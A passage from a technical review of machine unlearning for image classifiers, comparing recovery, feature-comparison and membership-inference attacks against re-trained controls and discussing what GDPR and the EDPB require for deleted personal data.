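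One of their reasons, that the loss on changed copies generally rises with the radius, is doubtful. It holds when an attack looks for the copy with the highest loss. But RURK's formal version looks for copies that the model still gets right, which means the lowest loss, and the lowest loss can't rise when the search covers a larger area. The conclusion may still be correct, because picking the lowest of many losses can put kinks in the function, and a larger area includes more pictures on which the loss may change quickly.

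Even then, a larger ε only means a weaker proven guarantee, and the models may be no easier to tell apart. The theorem also requires random noise in every update, which RURK doesn't add, and a private original model, whereas Hsu and colleagues trained theirs in the ordinary way. Their RURK models therefore have no formal guarantee at any τ, so the results can't be used to tell whether a larger radius weakens one.

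## 2025 to 2026: recovering forgotten information by other means

The noise test alters a forgotten picture at random and leaves the unlearned model unchanged. Other researchers have searched for the most effective alteration, trained the unlearned model further, or examined its internal features. Most of them recovered something that unlearning was supposed to remove. But recovering it suggests a trace only if the same procedure recovers less from a re-trained model.

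### Searching for a change that restores the old answer

Xuan and Li (2025), in *RUB*, use the original model as a guide. Their *unlearning mapping attack* records the probabilities that the original model gives a forgotten picture. It then adjusts the picture in small steps to bring the unlearned model's probabilities as close as possible to the recorded ones. Each step is

x ← x − η · sign(∇ₓ D(f_u(x), f_o(x₀))),

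where x₀ is the unaltered picture, f_o and f_u are the original and unlearned models, η is the step size, and D measures the difference between the two outputs, for example with the KL divergence. This is PGD with its usual purpose reversed. The original model labels nearly all of its training pictures correctly, so the attack is in effect a search for a copy that the unlearned model labels correctly.

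Xuan and Li first tested class unlearning with ResNet-50 networks. They removed one of CIFAR-10's ten classes and 20 of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy on the forgotten classes before and after the attack, which could change each colour value by at most 8/255. The ℓ1-sparse method fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty that shrinks the weights.

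| Model | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | Tiny-ImageNet, before | Tiny-ImageNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-trained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.55% | 99.96% | 79.01% | 99.99% |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0% | 98.30% | 45.99% | 99.99% |
| SalUn | 0% | 7.13% | 5.95% | 99.98% |

The ℓ1-sparse result on CIFAR-10 is the most telling. Before the attack, this model and the re-trained one had the same accuracy on the forgotten class, but a tiny change to each picture separated them almost completely. SalUn seems to have done much better on CIFAR-10, but its result varied widely across the ten random seeds, averaging 7.13% with a standard deviation of 9.59 points.

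The re-trained model is a good control because it never learned to give the missing label. It still has an output for "airplane", but training kept that output low for every picture. Even when Xuan and Li doubled the limit to 16/255, the model's accuracy stayed at 0%. The attack therefore can't make a network recognise a class it was never trained on, at least not with changes this small.

The same control fails when the forget set contains only some examples of each class. The re-trained CIFAR-10 model labeled 93.78% of the forgotten pictures correctly before the attack and 99.98% after it. The re-trained Tiny-ImageNet model's accuracy rose from 60.17% to 99.97%. Every unlearned model also ended above 99.9%, so the attack couldn't distinguish between models that had trained on the pictures and models that hadn't.

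This is ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples. An attack can push most classifiers toward almost any label they have learned, and here it pushes them toward the correct one. If a re-trained model misclassifies an unusual airplane as "bird", a perturbation of 8/255 is usually enough to change the label to "airplane".

Xuan and Li interpret these results differently. They conclude that re-training "still lacks sufficient robustness" and that an attacker can make the model recognise the forgotten pictures again. But a re-trained model was never trained on those pictures, so it can't be recognising them again. The disagreement comes from their definition of robust unlearning, which requires the model's output on every forgotten picture, and on all slightly altered copies, to differ from the original model's by some margin. A re-trained model violates this requirement whenever it correctly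 labels an unaltered forgotten picture with confidence similar to the original model's.

A smaller limit might make the attack useful for single examples. Researchers could measure the smallest change that produces the correct label in the unlearned model, then do the same for many re-trained models. If the unlearned model consistently needed a smaller change, that would be evidence of a trace. At a limit of 8/255, the attack succeeds on nearly every picture in every model, so any such difference is hidden. RUB also covers models that reconstruct or generate images, but it has no re-trained models as controls for them.

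### Fine-tuning on the retain set alone

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on the retain set, a common unlearning method, can also undo unlearning.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and chose 500 atypical airplane images, a tenth of that class, as the forget set. After unlearning these images with one of several methods, they fine-tuned the model on only the retain set for ten passes at a low learning rate. For many methods, accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A re-trained model given the same fine-tuning stayed at about 50%.

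The early relearning-time metric required training the model on the forgotten examples, so some of the recovered information could have come from the test itself. This attack uses none of them. The retain set also can't explain the recovery, because the re-trained model had the same retain set and didn't improve. The extra correct answers must come from information still in the unlearned model's weights. This is the best evidence so far that approximate unlearning can hide the influence of particular training examples without removing it.

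The effect depends on the choice of pictures. With typical airplanes, Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned models behaved much like re-trained ones, as one would expect from memorisation scores. If the original model labeled nearly all of the atypical airplanes correctly and re-trained models get half of them right, the atypical airplanes have an average memorisation score of about 0.5. For typical airplanes the score is close to zero, so there is hardly anything to recover, at least in terms of correct labels.

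Hsu and colleagues removed a random half of the airplanes, most of which were presumably ordinary. If residual knowledge has the same cause as this recovery, the minority of pictures with ratios above 1 should tend to have high memorisation scores.

Siddiqui and colleagues also looked for properties of the weights that predict whether the forgotten examples can be recovered. Models were more resistant to recovery if their weights had moved further from the original model's, or if they lacked *linear mode connectivity* with the original. Two models have this property if mixtures of their weights also work well. For example, if a weight is 2 in one model and 4 in the other, it is 3 in the halfway mixture, and all the other weights are averaged in the same way.

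A likely explanation is that many unlearning methods move the weights only a short way from the original ones, which fit all of the training data. Fine-tuning on the retain set then moves them back toward the original, and the model again classifies the forgotten pictures correctly. Siddiqui and colleagues used this idea to design methods that push the weights away from the original, and these resisted relearning much better. Still, a model can be far from the original without being close to a re-trained one, so distance alone doesn't show that the unlearning worked correctly.

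### Recovering a whole class from its features

In a classifier such as ResNet-18, most of the layers turn a picture into a list of numbers called *features*, and the last layer uses these to compute a score for each class. An unlearning method can stop the classifier from predicting a class by changing the last layer while leaving the features largely intact.

Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, exploit this with five pictures from the forgotten class. Their *prototypical relearning attack* has three steps:

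1. Run the five pictures through the unlearned model and average their features.
2. Scale this average to length 1 and use it as the last layer's new weights for the forgotten class.
3. Mix the new weights with the old ones so that accuracy on the retain set falls by no more than one percentage point.

For instance, if the average features are (3, 4), the new weights are (0.6, 0.8). If the old weights are (−0.4, 0.2), the attack mixes the two equally to give the class weights of (0.1, 0.5), without any training of the network.

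The next table shows accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Before attack | After attack | Difference from re-trained model after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-trained | 0.00% | 58.70% | 0 |
| Boundary Expanding | 0.00% | 99.98% | +41.3 points |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 95.34% | +36.6 points |
| Boundary Shrink | 3.82% | 72.96% | +14.3 points |
| Random labels | 0.84% | 64.08% | +5.4 points |
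| Fisher unlearning | 0.12% | 23.92% | −34.8 points |
| Spotter, strong setting | 0.00% | 0.24% | −58.5 points |

The re-trained model reached 58.70% even though it had never seen the class, because features that distinguish the nine other classes also help to distinguish the tenth, and five labeled pictures are enough to use them. More than half of SalUn's apparent recovery could therefore be ordinary learning from a few examples. The remaining 37 points are evidence that SalUn left the class better organised in the features than re-training would.

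In the mapping attack, however, this control stayed at 0%. The two results are compatible because the mapping attack leaves the last layer unchanged, while the prototype attack gives it new weights for the missing class. A re-trained model can have useful features for airplanes but lack an output that uses them.

Ha and colleagues measured the recovered accuracy on the forgotten training pictures. The original network had fitted its features to those pictures, but the re-trained model had not been trained on them. The difference could therefore come partly from memory of particular pictures and partly from general knowledge of the class. Testing on unseen pictures of the same class would help separate the two.

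Ha and colleagues propose a defence, Spotter, that penalises similarity between the features of forgotten pictures. This scatters the features, so their average is no longer a useful guide to the class. Spotter works against the attack, but the resulting 0.24% is far below the re-trained model's 58.70%, so the class becomes harder to learn than it would be for a network that had never seen it. Ha and colleagues would probably not consider this a flaw, because they argue that re-training is a limited standard for removing a class. It removes the effect of examples but not necessarily the concept. Their view is reasonable if the aim is to block a capability, but then the attack no longer measures whether training on the forget set left a trace.

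Damage to the network also lowers recovery. On CIFAR-100, SalUn's accuracy after the attack was 11.70%, compared with 44.58% for the re-trained model. SalUn's accuracy on the retain set was just 22.89%, so the network had little knowledge left to recover.

Refitting the whole last layer can also restore accuracy on a forgotten class. In *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), fine-tuning reduced a digit classifier's test accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. Refitting the last layer on all classes raised it to 97.7%, about the same as the 97.5% the original model reached after the same refit. A model can therefore have zero accuracy on a class and still have features that are very useful for recognizing it. This is weak evidence of a trace, though, because the refit uses labeled examples of the forgotten class, and features learned from the other nine digits may well be good enough to separate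 the tenth.

The attack in *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) removes the need for pictures. It generates random feature vectors and runs them through the classifier's last layer. It keeps the vectors that the layer classifies most confidently under their assigned labels, and relabels the least confident ones as the forgotten class. It then trains only the last layer on these vectors.

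Surprisingly, this can work even though the relabeled vectors needn't resemble real examples of the forgotten class. Dehghani and colleagues prove that one training step helps when, roughly, the average of the relabeled vectors points in a similar direction to the average features of real pictures from the class. Uncertain vectors are a sensible choice because they tend to lie near decision boundaries, where the removed class may once have had its own region.

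Dehghani and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with three types of network. They scored each attack by how much of the forgotten class it recovered and how much accuracy it preserved on the other classes, then subtracted the score for a model re-trained without the forgotten class. Several methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some allowed more than the re-trained model did. This excess shows that the features still support the class better than they would if the network had never seen it, but Dehghani and colleagues do not describe it as memorisation of the training pictures.

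### Comparing features with ten re-trained models

Feature comparisons can look for differences without first recovering a class. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, to compare the features of unlearned and re-trained models. If X and Y hold the two models' features, with one row per picture, then

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖).

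Each entry of XXᵀ measures how similar the first model's features are for two pictures. CKA is therefore high when the same pairs of pictures have similar features in both models, even if the features are in a different order.

Yong and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 and trained ten reference models without that class, plus an eleventh to check the test itself. CKA between re-trained models on the forgotten pictures varied by chance from about 0.78 to 0.84. The eleventh model was within the normal range, and the models produced by all seven unlearning methods were outside it.

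Yong and colleagues also fine-tuned models on five forgotten pictures and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on test pictures of the class. The table shows results from both experiments. Amnesiac and POUR-D are other unlearning methods, and POUR-D acts on the features as well as the answers.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | CKA with re-trained models, forgotten pictures | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Test accuracy on other classes at that point |
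|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-trained | 0.00% | 0.800 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 | – | – | – |
| SSD | 0.00% | 0.603 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 0.517 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 0.087 | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

SSD and POUR-D fit the title's claim that the class is "erased, but not gone". Both eliminated the class from the model's answers but brought its features only slightly closer to those of re-trained models, with similarity rising from 0.580 for the original model to 0.603 for SSD and 0.630 for POUR-D. Models unlearned with either method also relearned the class faster than re-trained models did, with less damage to the other classes.

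Amnesiac doesn't fit this pattern, because its features were the furthest from those of a re-trained model among the four methods in the table, yet none of its three runs relearned the class. A low CKA means that two models organise pictures differently, and a method can cause this either by leaving the original features in place or by disrupting them. A low score is evidence against successful unlearning in the strict sense, but it doesn't show that information remains.

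SCRUB's rapid relearning is equally misleading, because by the time the model recognised the forgotten class, it misclassified every test picture from the other classes. A model that answers "airplane" every time would score 100% on airplanes, so relearning speed is informative only alongside accuracy on the other classes.

 

Yong and colleagues also compared the directions in which unlearning and re-training shift the average features. This is weaker evidence than CKA because both shifts start from the same original features. If the average feature vectors of the original model and two re-trained models are unrelated and equally long, the two shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 means the same direction. The eleventh re-trained model scored 0.543 on the retained pictures, so much of that agreement could come from the shared starting point.

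### Damage and leftover influence among similar pictures

Dolgova and Stich found that unlearning harmed a digit classifier's performance on neighbouring pictures. They also removed half of the couches from CIFAR-100, much as Hsu and colleagues removed half of the airplanes from CIFAR-10, and performance fell on the remaining couches. Gradient ascent, for example, reduced accuracy on them to 66.6%, compared with 99.7% for re-training.

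Dolgova and Stich's results can also be used to test for traces of the forgotten couches. The next table shows each model's accuracy on the forgotten couches minus its accuracy on unseen test couches. Influence unlearning uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing examples. Local teacher distillation is their own method.

| Model | Forgotten couches | Unseen couches | Difference |
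|---|---|---|---|
| Re-trained | 47.4% | 49.6% | −2.2 points |
| Plain fine-tuning | 79.0% | 58.6% | +20.4 points |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6% | 31.0% | +37.6 points |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6% | 32.0% | +38.6 points |
| SalUn | 67.2% | 43.0% | +24.2 points |
| AMUN | 67.4% | 54.4% | +13.0 points |
| Local teacher distillation | 53.4% | 43.0% | +10.4 points |

The re-trained models did about equally well on both groups, as expected. Every unlearned model did better on the forgotten couches than on the unseen ones. General knowledge of couches can't easily explain this, since it would help with both. The figures are averages over five runs, but there are only 100 test couches, so the smaller differences are less certain.

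Gradient ascent shows why a residual knowledge ratio below 1 doesn't rule out a trace. It left accuracy 21.2 points higher than re-training did on the forgotten couch images, and 18.6 points lower on unseen ones. If noise makes the model process a forgotten couch more like other couches, the damage to its accuracy on unseen couches could outweigh the trace and lower the ratio.

Local teacher distillation is meant to avoid both problems. It trains a small network on the retained pictures most similar to the forgotten ones, then uses that network's probabilities as the new labels for the forget set. The small network correctly labeled 47.9% of the forgotten couches, close to the re-trained model's 47.4%. When Dolgova and Stich trained it on random retained pictures instead, it labeled only 0.3% correctly. A re-trained model's predictions on forgotten pictures thus seem to depend largely on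 similar pictures that remain in the training set.

Ha and colleagues measure damage near the forgotten pictures by testing the unlearned model on altered copies of them, made with a three-step PGD attack that changes each colour value by at most 0.03. The target for each copy is the original model's probabilities with the forgotten class removed and the rest rescaled to sum to 100%. If the forgotten class is "airplane" and the original model gives 60% to "airplane", 30% to "bird" and 10% to "ship", the target is 75% "bird" and 25% "ship". The further the unlearned model's probabilities are from this target, the worse its score.

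This test also uses small perturbations, but it measures something quite different from residual knowledge. It uses the original model as its reference, so a method can score well by changing that model very little. Re-training scored 0.238 on CIFAR-10, worse than seven of the nine existing unlearning methods. Boundary Expanding had the best score of the nine, at 0.096, but was also the easiest to reverse with five pictures.

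Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, examined leftover influence instead of damage. They built image collections in which some training pictures had several altered copies, then removed one picture and re-trained from scratch. They tried to reconstruct the removed picture from the model before and after re-training. After re-training, the reconstruction still resembled the picture if the training data contained similar copies, but no longer did if there were none.

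Xu and colleagues conclude that even re-training can fail to remove a picture's full influence. It is more accurate to say that similar pictures left in the training data supply the same information, since the re-trained model has, by the usual definition, forgotten the removed picture perfectly. They propose removing the similar pictures too before re-training, which amounts to choosing a larger forget set.

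The noise test handles this case correctly. If a near-copy of the forgotten airplane remains in the retain set, the re-trained model will probably recognise noisy copies of the airplane too. Both success rates then rise, and the ratio stays close to 1.

### Which results support the 2025 interpretation

Hsu and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as a trace of training on the forgotten picture. The other experiments support this interpretation to very different degrees.

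| Experiment | Forget set | Unlearned models | Re-trained models | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set (Siddiqui and colleagues) | Atypical airplanes | About 50% to nearly 100% for many methods | Stay at about 50% | Trace of particular pictures |
| Forgotten minus unseen couches (Dolgova and Stich) | Half a class | +10 to +39 points | −2 points | Trace of particular pictures |
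| Mapping attack on classes (Xuan and Li) | Whole class | Up to nearly 100% | Stay at 0% | Remaining knowledge of the class |
| Prototype attack (Ha and colleagues) | Whole class | 0.2% to nearly 100% | 59% | Remaining knowledge of the class, where recovery exceeds 59% |
| Mapping attack on single examples (Xuan and Li) | Some of each class | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Ordinary vulnerability to attacks |
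| Reconstruction with similar copies present (Xu and colleagues) | One picture | Picture still recoverable | Picture still recoverable | Influence of retained pictures |

Only the first two experiments concern traces of particular pictures and have a control that could have ruled out such traces. They make the 2025 interpretation more plausible, but neither involves noise, so they don't show that noisy copies reveal the same traces. A direct test would add noise to the atypical airplanes before fine-tuning the model on the retain set. If the pictures with the highest ratios also regained their correct labels after fine-tuning, the two methods would probably be detecting the same thing.

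## What residual knowledge means for privacy

A trace of a forgotten picture harms someone only if another person can exploit it. An attacker might learn that a person's data was in the training set, or might reconstruct the data itself. A system might also keep acting on data it should have forgotten, for example by accepting the face of a former customer.

The noise test is mainly relevant to whether a person's data was in the training set. The tester must already have a picture to make noisy copies of it, so the test can reveal something about the unlearned model's history but can't show that the picture's content leaks. The test is also somewhat relevant to a system that still accepts a former customer, but only if accepting someone means giving their picture a particular label.

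### Who could run the test

The test needs the forgotten picture, access to the unlearned model, and at least one model that never trained on the picture.

| Tester | Forgotten picture | Model for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Yes, until it deletes the file | Only if it re-trains |
| An auditor | If the company or the person supplies it | If the auditor can train one or have the company do so |
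| The person in the picture | Usually | None |
| An outsider | Only with a copy from elsewhere | Substitute models trained on similar data |

Hsu and colleagues argue that it is normal to assume access to the forgotten examples, because people have to supply their data or let the company retrieve it before the company can delete it. The assumption is reasonable for the company, but testing the model after unlearning requires someone to keep a copy of the picture that the company was supposed to erase.

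An outsider would pay about one cent to query a model with 100 noisy copies of an example, at the price that Choquette-Choo and colleagues reported for one commercial service. Most of the expense would come from training substitute models, which must be similar enough to the target for a fair comparison.

Even a clear result would not show that someone had asked for their data to be deleted. Suppose the target labels 95 noisy copies of a person's picture correctly, while 20 substitute models each label between 60 and 80 correctly. The outsider could infer that the target probably trained on the picture at some point, but the picture might still be in the retain set.

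### The smallest change that restores the label

Hsu and colleagues suggest a more direct attack for future research. The attacker would take a picture that the unlearned model mislabels and search for the smallest change that makes the model label it correctly. If a very small change is enough, the model may once have been trained on the picture.

An attacker can judge whether a change is "very small" only by comparing it with the changes other models need, as in label-only membership inference. Suppose the unlearned model needs a change of 0.1, while 20 substitute models that were not trained on the picture need between 0.2 and 0.6. By chance alone, the unlearned model would need the smallest change of the 21 about 5% of the time. If the attacker flagged every picture for which this happened, they would wrongly flag about 48 of 1,000 pictures that the model was never trained on.

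The attack also has nothing to measure when the model already labels the picture correctly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, noisy gradient descent mislabeled only about 11% of the forgotten pictures, so the smallest change needed to correct the label would be zero for the other 89%. An attacker could instead measure the picture's distance from the decision boundary, counting it as positive when the label is right and negative when it is wrong. An unusually high value would suggest that the model was trained on the picture, and an unusually low one would suggest over-unlearning.

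As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an implementation of this attack, so its success rate is unknown.

### Leaving a face payment system

Hsu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a customer who leaves a payment system based on face or palm recognition. They warn that an attacker might use the remaining traces to craft altered inputs and gain unauthorised access.

Face recognition usually works differently from the classifiers in the residual knowledge experiments. *Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) explains that a modern network turns each picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. The system then calculates the cosine similarity of two embeddings and treats the pictures as showing the same person if the similarity reaches a threshold. For the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 =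 0.96, which would pass a threshold of 0.5.

Several things would have to be true for the attack on the former customer to work:

- The company still has the customer's stored embedding and an account that can make payments. Without them, an altered picture has nothing to match.
- The attacker has a picture of the customer's face or palm and can get the altered version into the system. Changes of a few hundredths per colour value might not survive printing and a second camera.
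- The system rejects the unaltered picture but accepts the altered one. Otherwise the attacker doesn't need to alter it.
- A re-trained model would reject the altered picture. Otherwise the attack doesn't depend on a failure to unlearn.

The last condition is particularly doubtful. A face recognition network has to work for people it never trained on, or the company couldn't enrol new customers without re-training it. Öztürk and colleagues point out that a network re-trained without a person's pictures could therefore still match two pictures of that person. In their experiments, the network never trained on pictures of the people it was supposed to forget, so those pictures had no influence to remove.

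A different goal, called *adversarial forgetting*, is to change the network so that pictures of a chosen person from separate occasions no longer match, while pictures of everyone else still do. This would protect a former customer from recognition better than re-training would. But it might also identify the customer, because someone with two photographs of the same person could notice that the system fails to match them but still matches photographs of other people.

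Whether sample or class unlearning is the better comparison depends on what the system predicts.

| System | Closest setting | Expected behaviour of a re-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with one class per customer | Class unlearning | Never gives the former customer's label |
| Comparison of embeddings | Neither | May still match the former customer's pictures |
| Classifier for something else, such as age group | Sample unlearning | Often gives the correct label |

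In their main experiments, Hsu and colleagues removed half of the airplane images, which is like a customer deleting half of their photographs but keeping the account. Closing the account is closer to class unlearning, where the residual knowledge ratio is usually undefined. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) also defines forgetting as the removal of whole identities rather than single pictures, although it works with embeddings.

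If each customer has their own class, an attacker may not need any pictures to find out which customer left. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that generates an input for each class by maximising the model's confidence in that class. Inputs for the retained classes still reach high confidence, which helps the attacker identify the forgotten one.

Sample unlearning fits best when the label is unrelated to identity. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, consider models that predict a facial attribute or an age group, where a deletion request covers all the pictures of one person. A trace in such a model might reveal that the person was in the training data, but it couldn't be used to authorise a payment.

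Some evidence suggests that these models learn about individuals. *RULER* (2026) reports an experiment on a ResNet-18 that classified gender from 4,324 pictures of 158 people. Before the model unlearned 1% of the data, the paper's measure of identity information was 0.941, where 0.50 would mean no signal. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning left the signal largely intact. With only five runs, however, the statistical test couldn't give a p-value below 0.062, so none of the results could be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

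### Comparing the model before and after deletion

An attacker who has both the original and the unlearned model can learn much more than one who has only the unlearned model. Anyone who downloaded the original weights or saved the model's earlier answers could be in this position.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested such an attack in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. The attacker gets confidence scores for the same example from the original and unlearned models. A second classifier, which the attacker trained on pairs of shadow models, uses the two sets of scores to guess whether the company deleted that example.

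For the results below, Chen and colleagues deleted one example at a time and re-trained from scratch. The last two columns give the AUC.

| Data and model | Ordinary membership attack | Attack with both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records), decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.505 | 0.600 |
| MNIST, small neural network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
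| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The decision tree is the most striking case, because the ordinary attack was no better than guessing. A second version doesn't always help much, as the MNIST result shows. Both CIFAR-10 networks were badly overfitted, so a better-trained network might reveal less. The DenseNet, for example, labeled 94.2% of its training pictures correctly but only 47.7% of the test pictures.

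Seeing a model both before and after a deletion can expose more than seeing one version, because the same example can be compared across the two. If one model classifies a photograph of an airplane with a confidence of 0.95, it may have trained on that photograph, or the photograph may just be easy to classify. But suppose the confidence falls to 0.85 after a deletion, while the confidence for similar airplanes changes by about 0.01. The photograph is as easy as it was before, so its deletion becomes a much more likely explanation for the drop.

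These leaks don't depend on residual knowledge, since Chen and colleagues re-trained from scratch. Removing residual knowledge from the unlearned model wouldn't prevent them, and a method that overcorrects could make them worse. Under the strongest noise on CIFAR-10, the re-trained model's error on forgotten pictures was about 10 percentage points above the original model's, while RURK's was at least 45 points above it. An attacker with both the original model and its replacement might find the forgotten airplanes more easily after RURK than after re-training, unless RURK raises the error just as much on noisy copies of other airplanes.

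Chen and colleagues found that the attack still worked if the company published only the highest confidence score. Publishing only the predicted label stopped it, as did differential privacy. But publishing only labels doesn't stop every attack. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues that perturbs an example and compares the labels from the original and unlearned models. Of the existing attacks, this is probably the most similar to the one Hsu and colleagues propose, although Lu's attack requires the original model.

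A deletion can also affect the privacy of people who didn't ask for one. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) used both the original and unlearned models, and identified examples still in the training data more accurately than existing attacks did. Other attacks are designed to infer the label of the deleted data. According to *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024), approximate unlearning generally leaks more information about that label than exact unlearning does.

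### Reconstructing a deleted record

An attacker who has a simple model from before and after a deletion can sometimes recover the deleted data. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, demonstrated this for linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a record by a weight and adding the results. The attacker knows both versions' weights and has public data similar to the training data, but has never seen the deleted record.

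Let β⁺ be the weights before deletion, β⁻ the weights after re-training without the record, and x the record's features. Then

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx,

where α is a single unknown number and C is a matrix that describes how the features vary together in the training data. The attacker estimates C from the public data. To find α, the attacker uses the fact that such models usually include one feature that always equals 1. Suppose the left side comes to (0.6, −0.2, 0.2), and the last feature is the one that always equals 1. Then α must be 0.2, and dividing by it gives (3, −1, 1). The deleted person's two real features were 3 and −1.

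The method works because subtracting one model from the other cancels the contribution of everyone who stayed in the data. The difference can therefore reveal a whole record, even though each model on its own combines thousands of records. Bertran and colleagues found that standard membership inference on a similar linear model was about as accurate as guessing.

The attack can be extended to other models by approximating how deletion changes the weights. Applied to a logistic regression model that used 4,096 fixed random features of each picture, it reconstructed CIFAR-10 pictures that resembled the deleted ones. A fully trained deep network would probably be much harder to attack, because the approximation is less accurate and the randomness of training also changes the weights. Deleting many people's records together also mixes their contributions to the change in weights.

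These attacks also used full re-training. Bertran and colleagues recommend protections such as differential privacy. The noise test couldn't detect this problem because it uses the re-trained model as its reference, and that model is one of the two that expose the record.

### What data protection law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when a company processed it unlawfully. Hsu and colleagues say this right requires companies to remove the data from trained models as well as from databases. That goes further than the text of Article 17, which doesn't mention models. Whether the right covers a model depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data.

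In Opinion 28/2024, which guides national data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in its weights. Authorities have to judge each model separately.

A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data it trained on, the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities should consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", including the cost, the available technology and any other information an attacker might have. They may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use.

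This standard differs from equivalence to a re-trained model, which neither Article 17 nor the Opinion requires. A model could have a residual knowledge ratio of 1.1 and still be anonymous if nobody could realistically use the difference to learn about a person. Re-training also doesn't guarantee anonymity. If near-copies of a deleted photograph remain in the training data, a re-trained model might still reveal information about the person in it.

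Residual knowledge could still matter as evidence, because a ratio well above 1 might help a membership inference attack, which the EDPB names among the attacks companies might test against. But the noise test would have to work with the information and computing power a real attacker is likely to have. A comparison with a re-trained model that only the company has doesn't meet that condition.

The Opinion mentions unlearning only as one possible safeguard. A company that relies on its *legitimate interests* as the legal basis for training could let people report that a model has memorised their data, then assess unlearning techniques in response. The EDPB lists this among measures that can go beyond what the GDPR requires.

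If a company trained a model unlawfully, authorities have stronger powers. They can fine the company or order it to erase part of the data set. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole data set or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. When deciding that, they may consider whether the company could fix the problem another way, such as by re-training the model. Re-training is therefore a possible remedy, not the test of whether a company has complied. Velli (2024), in a legal commentary on the Opinion, also distinguishes a person's right to request erasure from the authorities' power to correct unlawful processing.

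### Proving that a company has deleted the data

The GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that they comply. An auditor can check that a record is gone from a database, but its deletion proves little about what remains in a model's weights. Fan and colleagues describe a similar limitation in their own system, which stores a separate summary of each person in an external memory. It is easy to confirm that someone's summary was removed, but this doesn't show that the rest of the network no longer holds information about them.

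A person who requests deletion can't easily check whether it worked. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that data owners have no re-trained model for comparison and usually have to trust the company. They also found that a dishonest company can pass existing verification checks while keeping information from the data it claims to have unlearned.

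The noise test wouldn't solve this problem. If the company supplies the re-trained model, the auditor has to trust that model too, and with only one re-trained model for comparison, the result could be due to chance. A good score also means less when a company has optimised for the test. RURK, for example, trains on noisy copies of the forgotten pictures, so its low ratio under the same kind of noise is weak evidence that it would resist other attacks. The EDPB reasons similarly about privacy tests in general, treating success against known attacks as evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

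An auditor could trust the results more if they had access to the training process and trained the reference models independently. A mathematical guarantee such as (ε, δ)-unlearning, where one exists, would reduce the need for such tests, but the auditor would still have to confirm that the company ran the procedure the proof covers.
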